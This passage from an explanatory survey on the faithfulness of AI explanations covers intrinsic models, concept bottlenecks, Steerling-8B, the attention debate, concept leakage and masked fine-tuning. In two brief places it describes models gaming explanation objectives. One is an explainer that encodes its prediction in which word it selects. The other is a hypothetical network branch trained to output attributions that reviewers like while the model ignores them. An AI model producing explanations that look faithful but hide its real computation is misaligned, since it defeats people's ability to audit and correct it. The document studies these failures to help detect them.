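The z_d are raw features or features the designers chose, a is a constant, and a neural network computes the coefficients π_d(x) separately for each input. Suppose a lender's network receives an applicant's income of 3 and debts of 2, in some convenient unit, and computes coefficients of 1.5 and −2. With a constant of 0.5, the score is 0.5 + 4.5 − 4 = 1. Another applicant may get different coefficients, but the last step is always a sum that a person can check. Lobet and Chiaromonte call this step the "second look". The network uses the data once to compute the coefficients and again in its last layer, which multiplies them by the data.

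When the concepts are raw features, the formula is the same as that of a self-explaining network. Lobet and Chiaromonte object to the learned concepts that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used for images, because people may label them inconsistently. Their own design avoids such labels, but the network that computes the coefficients remains opaque.

Lobet and Chiaromonte also give a reason for the premise that only one explanation is possible. When features are correlated, a method that uses only the model's outputs can divide the credit among them in several ways, but at most one division matches the attributions the model uses. The two-input example is an extreme case, because explanations A, B and C fit the training data equally well. An ordinary network may contain no attributions, in which case they regard any attribution as a rationalisation.

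PiNets meet the condition of immediate precedence by design, so the experiments test other qualities. Lobet and Chiaromonte report that in image classification PiNets identified the relevant pixels about as well as GradCAM, without losing predictive accuracy. This is evidence that the explanations can be useful, but agreement with the pixels that ought to matter does not measure fidelity. Their criteria include robustness, which they define as not relying heavily on irrelevant context, such as a litter box in a photograph of a cat. They do not claim that the explanations hold on data unlike the training data.

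### Reading a model from its weights

PiNets still need an input to produce an explanation. A model whose weights people can read directly would need no input, so its explanation would not depend on a data sample that might be unrepresentative. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) built small networks of this kind, called χ-nets, in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*.

Most networks apply a non-linear function after each set of weights, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. What the weights do together then depends on which units a particular input switches on. A χ-net uses bilinear layers instead. Each unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them:

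output = (Σ aⱼ·xⱼ)·(Σ bₖ·xₖ) = Σ aⱼ·bₖ·xⱼ·xₖ.

The products aⱼ·bₖ form a table that shows how strongly each pair of inputs interacts. If the two sums are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, the output is x1² − x2². The cross terms cancel, so the weights alone show that the two inputs do not interact. The network also receives a constant input of 1, which allows simpler terms, such as the model 4·x1 as the product of 4·x1 and 1.

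Stacking layers produces polynomials of higher degree, up to 2^L with L layers, so writing out every term soon becomes impossible. Dooms and colleagues avoid this by treating the network as a tensor network, a chain of multidimensional tables of numbers that mathematicians know how to simplify. Working from the weights, their algorithm rewrites the tables without changing what the network computes, ranks the internal dimensions by importance and discards the least important ones.

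The researchers tested a three-layer χ-net that recognises digits in photographs of house numbers with about 85% accuracy. They could discard about 70% of its dimensions without losing accuracy. The decomposition also showed that the first two bilinear layers were close to linear, since interactions with the constant input accounted for about 90% of the size of their tables. The researchers used this near-linearity to trace features of the final layer back to the pixels, and obtained recognisable digits.

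The paper's summary describes the accuracy of χ-nets as equal to that of ordinary networks, but its own results show a small loss.

| Number of layers | Accuracy of the χ-net | Accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

This is the closest match to the premise about unfamiliar inputs, because a description derived from the weights has no training distribution of its own. Dooms and colleagues do not claim out-of-distribution robustness, and they list bringing the dataset into the decomposition as ongoing work. Discarding dimensions makes the description approximate again. They can bound the size of the discarded part relative to the whole network, but leave bounding the resulting prediction error to future work. They expect deeper models, in which many layers interact, to be harder to interpret fully.

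### Concept bottlenecks

Polynomials in pixels may be exact without being in terms that a doctor or a judge would use. A concept bottleneck makes the model pass its information through such terms. It has two stages:

x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c).

The function φ turns the input into a list of concepts that people have named, and ψ predicts the outcome from that list. If ψ is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of concepts. Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the outcome, and it penalises errors in predicting either.

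Suppose a model for chest X-rays gives "cloudy patch" a value of 0.9 and "fluid" a value of 0.2, with weights of 3 and 2. The infection score is 2.7 + 0.4 = 3.1. A radiologist who sees that the patch is only a shadow can set "cloudy patch" to 0, and the score falls to 0.4. La Rosa notes that users can inspect the concepts and intervene on them, but that the bottleneck limits what the network can express and usually makes it less accurate than a black box.

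The fidelity premise applies only to the step from concepts to prediction. The weighted sum does not explain how φ computed 0.9, and critics have raised the separate question of whether that value really represents a cloudy patch.

### Guide Labs' diagnosis of post-hoc methods

In August 2026, a team at Guide Labs extended concept bottlenecks to a large language model and specified what an intrinsic explanation should guarantee. The team includes Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 sanity checks on saliency maps, and Andreas Madsen, who had tested the self-explanations of language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trace the failures of post-hoc methods to a single cause, training that rewards only prediction. Such training does not optimize a model to divide its internal activity into meaningful units, treat a missing word sensibly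 or write explanations that match its computation. Post-hoc methods assume that these structures exist and try to recover them.

Some of their examples are explanations that do not predict what happens when someone changes the model or its input. Probes detect information that the model may not use. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, while people usually want to know what would happen if a word were missing. The reasoning a language model writes out may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. They also cite a study of sparse autoencoders by Korznikov and colleagues, in which different random seeds led to different sets of features. Random baselines also matched fully trained autoencoders on two kinds of test. This result is more damaging because it suggests that good scores on those tests do not depend on what the autoencoder learned.

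SHAP and similar methods have a different fault. They rely on how the model responds to inputs unlike its training data. Madsen and colleagues accept that any of these methods may succeed in a particular case, but object that ordinary training does not guarantee it.

Proponents of intrinsic explanations also discuss the problem of equally accurate models with different explanations. They propose fixing the list of concepts, the symbol for a missing word and the additive form of the explanation before training, so that explanations from different training runs would use the same terms. This would make the explanations easier to compare, but they could still disagree because each run would produce different parameters.

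### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions. The conditions apply to particular kinds of explanation and change. They do not require people to understand every part of the model.

| Condition | What it requires | How the Guide Labs model aims to meet it |
|---|---|---|
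| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output | A concept layer sits directly before the output layer |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change within a tolerance ξ | The output is a sum of concept contributions |
| Validity | Training has covered the altered states that the explanation relies on | Training hides random words behind a mask symbol |
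| Interpretation | The human description of each variable is accurate | The training text carries concept labels |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a share ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | Extra penalties in training limit the unexplained part |

For agreement, let Δ be the observed change in an output score when somebody makes a change, and Δ̂ the change that the explanation predicts beforehand. The condition is

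|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.

Infidelity is the average of this gap squared. In the two-input example, setting x1 to 0 at (1, 1) gives a gap of 0 for explanation A and 4 for explanation B.

Nativeness, agreement and validity make up what Madsen and colleagues call causal faithfulness, and interpretation and coverage make up semantic faithfulness. The distinction matters when a variable contains more than its name suggests. If a variable named "sports" also carries information about gender, an explanation can correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, even though the name describes only part of what changed.

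In the two-input model, removing x1 from (1, 1) creates (0, 1), which never occurs in training, so this change fails the validity condition even though explanation A predicts its effect perfectly. The definition therefore does not count explanation A as faithful, although it describes the function exactly. This definition makes sense if, as Hase and colleagues argued, people want to know what a model learned from data, but it is too strict for an auditor who is checking unusual inputs.

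The condition is also narrower than the premise about unfamiliar inputs, which is that the explanation is true wherever the model runs. Madsen and colleagues guarantee agreement only for changes that training has covered. Validity solves the problem of strange inputs that an explainer creates, but it does not ensure that the explanation is true for a new population of patients or borrowers.

### How Steerling-8B explains its outputs

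Guide Labs built these conditions into Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Most language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Steerling-8B instead learns to restore tokens that are randomly replaced with a mask symbol during training. It therefore learns to treat the symbol as marking a position about which nothing is known.

To obtain concept labels, the team built Atlas, a system that tags passages of text, groups the tags into more than 33,000 concepts and labels new passages automatically. Atlas labelled over a trillion tokens, far more than people could have labelled by hand.

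The concept layer takes the model's internal representation h, a long list of numbers, and splits it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The part k̂ is a sum of named concepts, each with its own learned direction and an activation between 0 and 1. The part û is a similar sum of concepts without names, which the model finds by itself, and ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the score for a token y splits in the same way:

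score(y) = k̂·W(y) + û·W(y) + ε·W(y),

where W(y) is the list of output weights for that token. Suppose the token is "doctor". The named concept "medicine" contributes 2.0 and "sports" contributes −0.1, the unnamed concepts contribute 1.5, and the remainder contributes 0.2, for a score of 3.6. Switching off "medicine" in this layer, with everything else held fixed, lowers the score by exactly 2.0. The tolerance ξ for such a change is therefore zero.

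This exactness is easy to achieve, because ε is defined as the part of h that the concepts leave over. The three terms would add up correctly for any choice of concepts, even a useless one. Madsen and colleagues recognise that if the model relied mostly on ε, the decomposition would be exact but practically uninformative. They discourage this by randomly dropping ε during training, and by training the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones miss. Another penalty discourages the named and unnamed concepts from carrying the same information.

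Their measure of coverage is the share of the score's total magnitude that comes from concepts:

coverage = (|k̂·W(y)| + |û·W(y)|) / (|k̂·W(y)| + |û·W(y)| + |ε·W(y)|).

For "doctor" the figure is (1.9 + 1.5)/3.6, or 94%. The named concepts alone account for only 1.9/3.6, or 53%. The figure can therefore be high even when a prediction depends largely on concepts nobody has named, and a reader would need both percentages to judge how much of the output is explained in words.

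Steerling-8B offers two further kinds of explanation, but neither is intrinsic in La Rosa's sense. It uses integrated gradients, with the mask symbol as the baseline, to show which input tokens mattered. Both the symbol and the original token appear in training, which makes this a better baseline than an arbitrary one. But the method also averages over blends of the two, which masking never produces. Steerling-8B also retrieves similar passages from its training data to show where an output may have come from. Madsen and colleagues state that this measures similarity and does not reveal whether a passage influenced the output.

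### The cost of Steerling-8B

All the performance figures for Steerling-8B come from its developer, Guide Labs, which trained it on 1.2 trillion tokens, followed by 150 billion tokens with more code and mathematics. Madsen and colleagues compared it with open models of similar size that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of their average benchmark performance. The comparison shows that an interpretable model of this size can be usable, but it cannot separate the effect of the concept layer on performance from the effect of less training.

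A series of smaller models provides a better test of how much the concept layer reduces performance. The team trained these models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computation, and included both ordinary next-token models and models that restore hidden tokens. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the computation used to train it. Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer shifted the exponents of the scaling laws by a small, fixed amount for each type of model. They conclude that the loss in performance from interpretability does not grow with scale.

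That conclusion needs some care, because when two models' exponents differ by a fixed amount, the ratio of their errors changes with the amount of computation. If the error is proportional to C^α, where C is the amount of computation, a difference of 0.001 in the exponents changes that ratio by about 0.7% for every thousandfold increase in C. A small enough difference in exponents would hardly matter in practice.

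The concept layer's share of the parameters shrinks as models grow, from about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to about 4% in Steerling-8B. The team expects it to be below 1% in the largest models if the list of concepts stays the same. Madsen and colleagues also report that larger models predicted the labelled concepts more accurately and that less of their output came from the unexplained remainder.

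## Where intrinsic explanations fall short

In Steerling-8B, the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the score they explain. This explanation can still mislead if a concept is misnamed, because people rely on the names to interpret the contributions. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* warns that many supposedly interpretable designs, such as attention, later proved not to give faithful explanations.

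### What an attention weight applies to

The dispute about attention began with recurrent networks, which were common in language processing before transformers. The networks in question read a text in both directions and produce a list of numbers, the hidden state h, for each word. Attention gives each hidden state a weight α between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, and the prediction depends on the weighted average of the hidden states:

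ŷ = σ(θ·Σ αₜ·hₜ),

where t runs over the words, θ is the list of output weights and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The attention weights exist before the prediction and enter it through a simple sum. By the premise about fidelity they should explain it, and many researchers presented them as heatmaps over the text.

If attention weights explain a model's prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both in *Attention is not Explanation*. A network scored one film review at 0.01 (clearly negative), and its attention weights highlighted the word "waste". When Jain and Wallace replaced the weights with others that highlighted "was" and kept everything else fixed, the score remained 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of 0.006.

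They then searched systematically for the replacement weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For a large share of texts, the new weights had almost nothing in common with the old. The main exception was hospital notes that the network classified as belonging to diabetic patients. In those notes, a few words reveal the diagnosis, and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

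Attention also agreed poorly with gradients. Their rank correlation averaged 0.37 on long film reviews and about 0.1 on posts about baseball and hockey. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both.

That contrast points to the cause Jain and Wallace suspected, which is that the hidden state at one word in a recurrent network also carries information about the other words. Suppose the text is "what a waste" and the three hidden states, multiplied by θ, give −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7, because each reflects the tone of the whole phrase. Changing the weights from 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 moves the weighted sum from −4.67 to −4.53 and the output from 0.009 to 0.011. If each hidden state described only its own word, the three values might be 0.2, 0 and −5.9, and the same change of weights would raise the output from 0.009 to 0.39.

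### The defence of attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the weak correlations but objecting to the replaced weights. A network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the model, so the weights are not arbitrary. Jain and Wallace had cut that component off. They had also searched for replacement weights separately for each text, which leaves a lot of freedom when an average film review has 179 weights and the output is a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second set of weights that works does not make the first set false.

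"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the networks needed attention by fixing all the attention weights at the same value. On two collections of news texts, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, so those tasks could not settle whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. On clinical notes used to predict diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then trained complete rival networks, each with its own attention component, to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. The training minimised

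loss = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ·KL(α_a ‖ α_b),

where TVD measures the difference between the two networks' predictions, KL the difference between their attention weights, and λ how much the second difference counts. This is harder than changing weights text by text, because one set of parameters has to work for all texts. It was still possible. On film reviews, a rival scored 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902, and the divergence between their attention weights was 0.615 on a scale that ends at 0.693. On the diabetes notes, a rival with a similar divergence dropped to 0.690.

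Finally, they gave the attention weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation and measured how well it did the task. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
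| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival recurrent network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best guide on three of the four tasks, and the rival's were usually poor. Ordinary attention therefore gives high weight to words that matter for the task, but this does not show whether the recurrent network relied on those words when it made its prediction. A rival that attends to "was" can predict well because its hidden state at "was" summarises the sentence, but the simple network cannot use that summary.

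The later evidence is mixed. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not produce different attention with the rival-training method on question answering or on judging whether one text implies another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that changes to training can make rival attention harder to find. So how easily attention can be manipulated depends on the task and the training. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves conclude that the existence of rivals should make anyone looking for the one true explanation of a prediction cautious.

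Researchers have since moved towards intervention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes 2019 experiments by Serrano and Smith in which removing heavily weighted words often had little effect, while removing lightly weighted ones sometimes ruined the prediction. It concludes that raw attention weights alone cannot establish what caused an output, and that researchers have to switch components off and observe the result. Extrinsic explanations have to pass the same kind of test.

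The weights are accurate, since the network does multiply the hidden state at "waste" by 0.8. But that weight applies to the hidden state, and it is a mistake to interpret it as describing the word.

### Rationalisation inside a model

Lobet and Chiaromonte warned that an attribution computed inside a model can fail to explain the model if the model doesn't use the attribution or transforms it too much afterwards. For example, a network could have one branch that outputs 4·x1 and another that outputs the attributions (0, 4). Both branches run every time the network makes a prediction, and training may have optimized the second to produce attributions that reviewers like. Someone who can edit the network can show that the prediction doesn't depend on the second branch by deleting it, since the predictions stay the same, but inspecting the attributions may not reveal this. In Lobet and Chiaromonte's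 illustration, the explanation marks one half of a cat's body while the model uses the other half, and both halves look like sensible evidence of a cat to a person.

Attributions are harder to test when they are made far upstream of the output. A B-cos network, for example, can be written as a weighted sum of its inputs, but only by rewriting the formula to collapse all the later layers into one function. The network itself multiplies by the inputs in the first layer, many steps before the output.

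Lobet and Chiaromonte's remedy, a sum in the last layer, solves both problems but leaves another, because its coefficients depend on the whole input. Suppose a lender's network multiplies income by 1.5 for applicants from one half of a city and by 0.5 for the rest, and gives the postcode a coefficient of zero. An income of 3 then contributes 4.5 points in one half and 1.5 in the other. The explanation lists income with correct numbers but omits the postcode, even though the postcode changes the score by three points.

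A feature's coefficient may depend on something the explanation leaves out, a danger discussed under the name of robustness to context. One test is to multiply each feature by its coefficient and run the model again on the result. If the postcode had a coefficient of zero, it is now blank, and a change in the coefficient of income is a sign that this coefficient depended on the postcode. An auditor could also change the postcode directly and see whether the coefficient of income changes. The explanation needs this testing even though its form guarantees that the features' contributions add up to the model's output.

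### How a concept comes to carry more than its name

A concept bottleneck passes only named concepts to the final stage, but hidden influences of this kind can still enter through the concepts' values. Training usually requires only that each value predict whether its concept is present, not that it contain nothing else. In the terms of *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the value must be sufficient for the concept but need not be minimal. Researchers call it leakage when a value also carries other information that helps the prediction.

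A small case shows how it works. Suppose every patient in a group has a cloudy patch on the lung, half of them have an infection, and in the training data the infected half are exactly those whose X-rays carry a hospital's marker. The network gives the concept "cloudy patch" a value of 0.9 when the marker is present and 0.8 when it is absent. Both values are above 0.5, so the concept is right for every patient. The final stage computes

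score = 30·(cloudy patch) − 24,

which gives 3 with the marker and 0 without it. A radiologist reads that the patch contributed 27 points to one patient's score and 24 to the other's. The arithmetic is exact, but the patients do not differ in their patches. If she is certain that the second patient has a patch and raises the value from 0.8 to 1, the score jumps to 6, higher than that of any infected patient. Her correction was medically true, and it made the prediction worse.

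Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even when the concept stage is trained without any information about the final task. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", which were both false for every remaining picture. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's values for the two concepts. The correct concept labels would have allowed no more than 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%.

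The reason is that the concept stage outputs a probability. A digit that looks slightly more like a four gets a slightly higher value, and these small differences preserve part of the layout of the data. The values for "is a four" correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the pictures varied most, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was positive if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the bottleneck contained concepts for only two of them. When those two have opposite signs, the third determines the label, so predictions based on the first two alone are no better than chance. The best achievable AUC using only these two quantities is 0.875. (AUC is the probability that a positive case gets a higher score than a negative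 one, with ties counted as half.) The model reached 0.999 because joint training had also encoded the third quantity in the two concept values.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. A model predicts concepts such as tumour grade from biopsies and uses them to recommend cancer treatment, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in the value for grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to grade.

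### Measuring leakage and preventing it

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing predicted concepts with true ones. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) writes their two scores in a normalised form. Let cᵢ be the true value of a concept, ĉᵢ the predicted value and y the label. Mutual information, I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and entropy, H, measures how much there is to reveal. Then

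concepts-task leakage = max(0, [ I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ] / H(y)),

interconcept leakage = max(0, [ I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) ] / √(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ))).

In the X-ray case, everybody has a patch, so the true concept contains no information about infection, but infection can be determined exactly from the predicted value. The concepts-task leakage is therefore (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. Parisini and colleagues report that their scores strongly predict how models behave when people correct concepts.

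*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four designs, with one training run for each.

| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck (ProbCBM) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based bottleneck (ECBM) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

A concept embedding model represents each concept by a long list of numbers instead of a single number. The user sees one value, such as 0.9, but the model's final stage uses the whole list, which can hold much more information. Parisini and colleagues argue that this extra information is the main source of the model's high accuracy.

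*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes the energy-based design as a way to reduce leakage, and its leakage scores are near zero. According to *Measuring What Matters*, the scores are low because the design predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts can be free of leakage. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only for a model that predicts from its concepts.

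Single runs cannot show how much these figures vary, and the estimates also depend on the tools used. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested another measure, mainly on synthetic data, and found that its stability depends on the choice of classifier used in the measurement. Concept accuracy cannot replace a leakage measure, because accurate concepts can still leak, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes. The paper adds that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly harm performance.

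The simplest remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before the final stage. In the X-ray case, both patients would then have a value of 1, and the information about the marker would be lost. Parisini and colleagues hold that such "hard" bottlenecks cannot, by definition, leak, provided the concept stage is also trained separately from the final one. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe much of the data. The two positions are compatible, because a set of true answers may be jointly informative without any one answer carrying information beyond its own concept, and this is not leakage under the two scores above. A reader could still wrongly conclude that the individual concepts matter to the task. Rounding also leaves mistakes in place, so if the detector errs mostly on infected patients, its errors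 still carry information about infection.

Rounding loses useful information when the concepts are incomplete. In the cancer example, a model without leakage would ignore whether the tumour had spread. Some designs instead let extra information bypass the concepts openly, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) observes that restricting such models to their concepts can make them substantially less accurate. An open bypass seems better than a hidden one, since a reader at least learns that the model uses more than the concepts.

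Guide Labs' unnamed concepts serve this purpose in Steerling-8B, but a separate channel is not enough. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled variable for the missing third quantity, it sometimes failed to capture it and sometimes picked up information about the other two. Making the concepts uncorrelated did not stop leakage either, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs use training penalties to keep each concept close to its annotations, and they test whether people recognise the concepts from characteristic evidence. This can show that a name is sensible, but a name that fits the evidence well may still omit something that the variable carries.

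### Different explanations from one model and from retrained ones

Leakage also weakens the consistency premise that a fixed model and input have only one intrinsic explanation. This is true if the designers have decided which quantities count as the explanation, but ordinary transformers have no such designated quantities. A researcher can use the last layer's attention weights as the explanation, or combine the weights of all layers by attention rollout, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes as the product of the matrices (A + I)/2, where A holds one layer's attention weights and I is the identity matrix.

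Two explanations calculated only from a model's own weights can disagree, even though repeating either calculation gives the same result. For example, a two-layer network might read a two-word text, with each word attending only to the other in the first layer and only to itself in the second. Judging by the last layer alone, the first position appears to depend entirely on the first word. Rollout, which combines both layers, gives each word half the weight.

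Retraining can also change the explanation. In the two-input task, a linear model had weights of 2.4 and 1.6 after one random start and 1.6 and 2.4 after another. Wiegreffe and Pinter's rival networks are a more extreme example, matching the original's accuracy on film reviews with very different attention.

The alternative models were trained to have different attention weights, but ordinary retraining can also change the weights considerably. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the original model from eight random starting points. The attention weights changed surprisingly little on sentences from film reviews, but varied almost arbitrarily on the notes of patients without diabetes, perhaps because no particular word indicates that a disease is absent.

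Madsen and colleagues reply that every run of their training procedure produces explanations in the same terms, which is partly convincing. If the explanations from two runs both include a contribution from "medicine", one can subtract one number from the other. This is impossible with two sparse autoencoders whose features share no names.

The runs can still disagree. The earlier score of 3.6 for "doctor" included 2.0 from "medicine" and 1.5 from unnamed concepts. A second run could reach the same score with 0.7 from "medicine", 2.8 from unnamed concepts and the other terms unchanged. The share of the score from named concepts would fall from 53% to 17%, and there would be no shared vocabulary for comparing the unnamed concepts across runs. Even comparing "medicine" across runs assumes that the variable carries the same information in both, and leakage can make this false.

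Developers can get closer agreement by giving the training problem a single best solution. In the two-input task, a very small penalty on the sum of the squared weights leads every run to weights of about 2 and 2, because 2² + 2² is less than 2.4² + 1.6². Explanation C, 2·x1 + 2·x2, is then true of the model and the same every time. This agreement is more valuable than agreement between smoothed explanations of unstable models because it comes from the model itself. But the equal split comes from the developer's choice of penalty, not from the data.

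### A "wet road" detector in another city

Let x1 in the model f(x) = 4·x1 now be the output of a detector labelled "wet road", and let f be the number of metres that a car adds to its distance from the vehicle ahead. In the city where the developers collected their data, every shiny road was wet. In another city, freshly laid asphalt shines even when it is dry, so the detector fires and the car drops back four metres. The formula describes exactly how the model computed the added distance, but the resulting explanation, that the road is wet, is false.

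The formula and the label in the explanation need separate scores. Suppose the detector fires on 300 of 1,000 photographs in the first city, all of wet roads, and on 400 of 1,000 in the second, 100 of them of dry asphalt. The formula matches the model on every photograph in both cities. The label is right for all 300 photographs in the first city but for only 300 of the 400 (75%) in the second. Strictly, "wet road" was already the wrong name in the first city, but no photograph there distinguished it from "shiny road".

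*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) distinguishes three ways in which a concept model can fail on new data. In the first, the inputs look different and the concept stage misreads them, as with the asphalt. In the second, the concepts occur in different proportions or combinations, and the final stage may predict wrongly from them. In the third, the list lacks a concept that the new setting requires, such as "ice". In an icy city, the detector could correctly report that a road is not wet, and the car would keep too short a distance. The explanation would be true of the model and its label accurate, but the prediction would be dangerous. A fall in accuracy therefore does not show whether the explanation has failed. To find out, someone has to compare the concept values with the actual road conditions.

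This comparison can miss leakage. If the hospital in the X-ray example starts putting its marker on every image, every patient in the group will get a value of 0.9 for "cloudy patch" and a score of 3. Checking only whether the concept is correctly above or below 0.5 will find no errors, because every patient does have a patch. The auditor can see the marker's effect only by adding and removing it and tracking the concept's exact value.

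Intrinsic explanations have a practical advantage here. A person who sees that the road is dry can set x1 to 0, which removes the extra distance, whereas correcting a surrogate does not change how the car behaves. This advantage depends on the concept being clean, as the radiologist's correction showed. Checking an intrinsic explanation also takes more work than checking a surrogate, because it requires somebody who knows which roads are wet.

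### What survives of the premises

An intrinsic explanation is faithful for the steps that come after the named concepts. If a concept enters the output through a sum, its contribution is exact on every input, which a surrogate that only approximates the model cannot guarantee. Experiments are still needed to determine how the model computed the concept and what other information the concept carries. The explanation is also consistent across repeated runs on one model, and across readers of that model once its designers have settled what counts as the explanation. If the data change, the formula still holds, but the concept names may no longer be accurate.

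Intrinsic explanations can also be too long for anyone to read in full. Linear models with very many features are hard to read, and Lobet and Chiaromonte point out that decision trees also become hard to read as they grow. A forest of 1,000 trees that each apply 20 tests bases one prediction on 20,000 test results, all of them open to inspection. Methods such as RuleFit, which combines rules from trees in a linear model, can give shorter explanations with reasonable accuracy, but only by changing the model. Steerling-8B has the same problem, with more than 33,000 named concepts.

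In practice, a user will see a shortened list. Suppose the ten largest concepts contribute 1.4 to a score of 3.6. The list is now an approximation and, like a surrogate, can mislead by what it omits. For each prediction, the developer can calculate the size of the omission from the model's own arithmetic, here 2.2 points, and print it under the list, whereas the error of a surrogate has to be measured by running the model.

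## Training a model so that extrinsic explanations hold

How well a surrogate fits depends on the model as well as the surrogate. LIME works best if the model is nearly linear around the input, and removal tests are valid only if the model can handle missing words. Ordinary training doesn't ensure either condition, but developers can train a model to meet both and still use an extrinsic explainer.

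Madsen and colleagues argue for this approach in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*. They agree with advocates of intrinsic explanations that we shouldn't expect faithful explanations of a model that wasn't designed to be explained, and with advocates of post-hoc explanations that general-purpose models tend to predict well and suit more tasks. But both camps have a poor record. Few companies have the expertise to build their own interpretable networks, and many such networks constrain only part of the computation and leave the rest opaque. Post-hoc methods come without guarantees, so researchers keep proposing and debunking them, and nobody could tell if a faithful one had appeared.

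Madsen and colleagues describe three alternatives: train a model so that a particular explanation method becomes faithful to it, build a model that makes faithfulness easy to measure, or train a model to explain itself. They present these as ideas that still need testing. In one early attempt, researchers trained an explainer, which selects part of the input, together with a predictor, which receives only that part. The explainer often learned to encode the prediction in its selection. For example, it could select "the" in every favourable review and "a" in every unfavourable one, so the predictor could classify the review from that word alone. Training the two separately prevents this, but the explainer may still be unfaithful on inputs unlike the training data.

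### Making missing words familiar

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, made removal tests valid by changing how they adapted RoBERTa to particular tasks. RoBERTa is a language model first trained to restore words hidden behind a mask symbol. That training hides only about 15% of the words, and a model is likely to lose its ability to handle the symbol when it is later trained on a task with complete texts.

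Masked fine-tuning leaves half of each training batch intact. For each example in the other half, it picks a random rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the words. (Steerling-8B also learns from randomly masked text.) On 16 classification tasks, this did not reduce performance on complete texts, though the models needed somewhat more training. When every word is masked, a model should do about as well as one that always predicts the most common class. Ordinary models did worse, but models trained with masked fine-tuning did not.

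Random masking does not cover every pattern of missing words equally well, and an explanation selects particular patterns. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar therefore tested whether texts masked according to each explanation were out-of-distribution, by comparing the model's activations on them with its activations on randomly masked texts. The texts consistently passed as in-distribution only after masked fine-tuning, with a few exceptions when every word was masked. Passing does not prove that a text is in-distribution, because the test can only detect texts that are not.

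One way to score an explanation method is to mask the highest-ranked words, recompute the ranking, and repeat until no words are left. The score is the area, in percent, between the model's resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking. A score of zero means the method did no better than chance.

| Explanation method | Film-review sentences | Synthetic reading task |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, with signs | −3.7 | 19.7 |
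| Size of the gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, with signs | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Masking one word at a time, with signs | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Search for the best order of masking | 56.4 | 41.1 |

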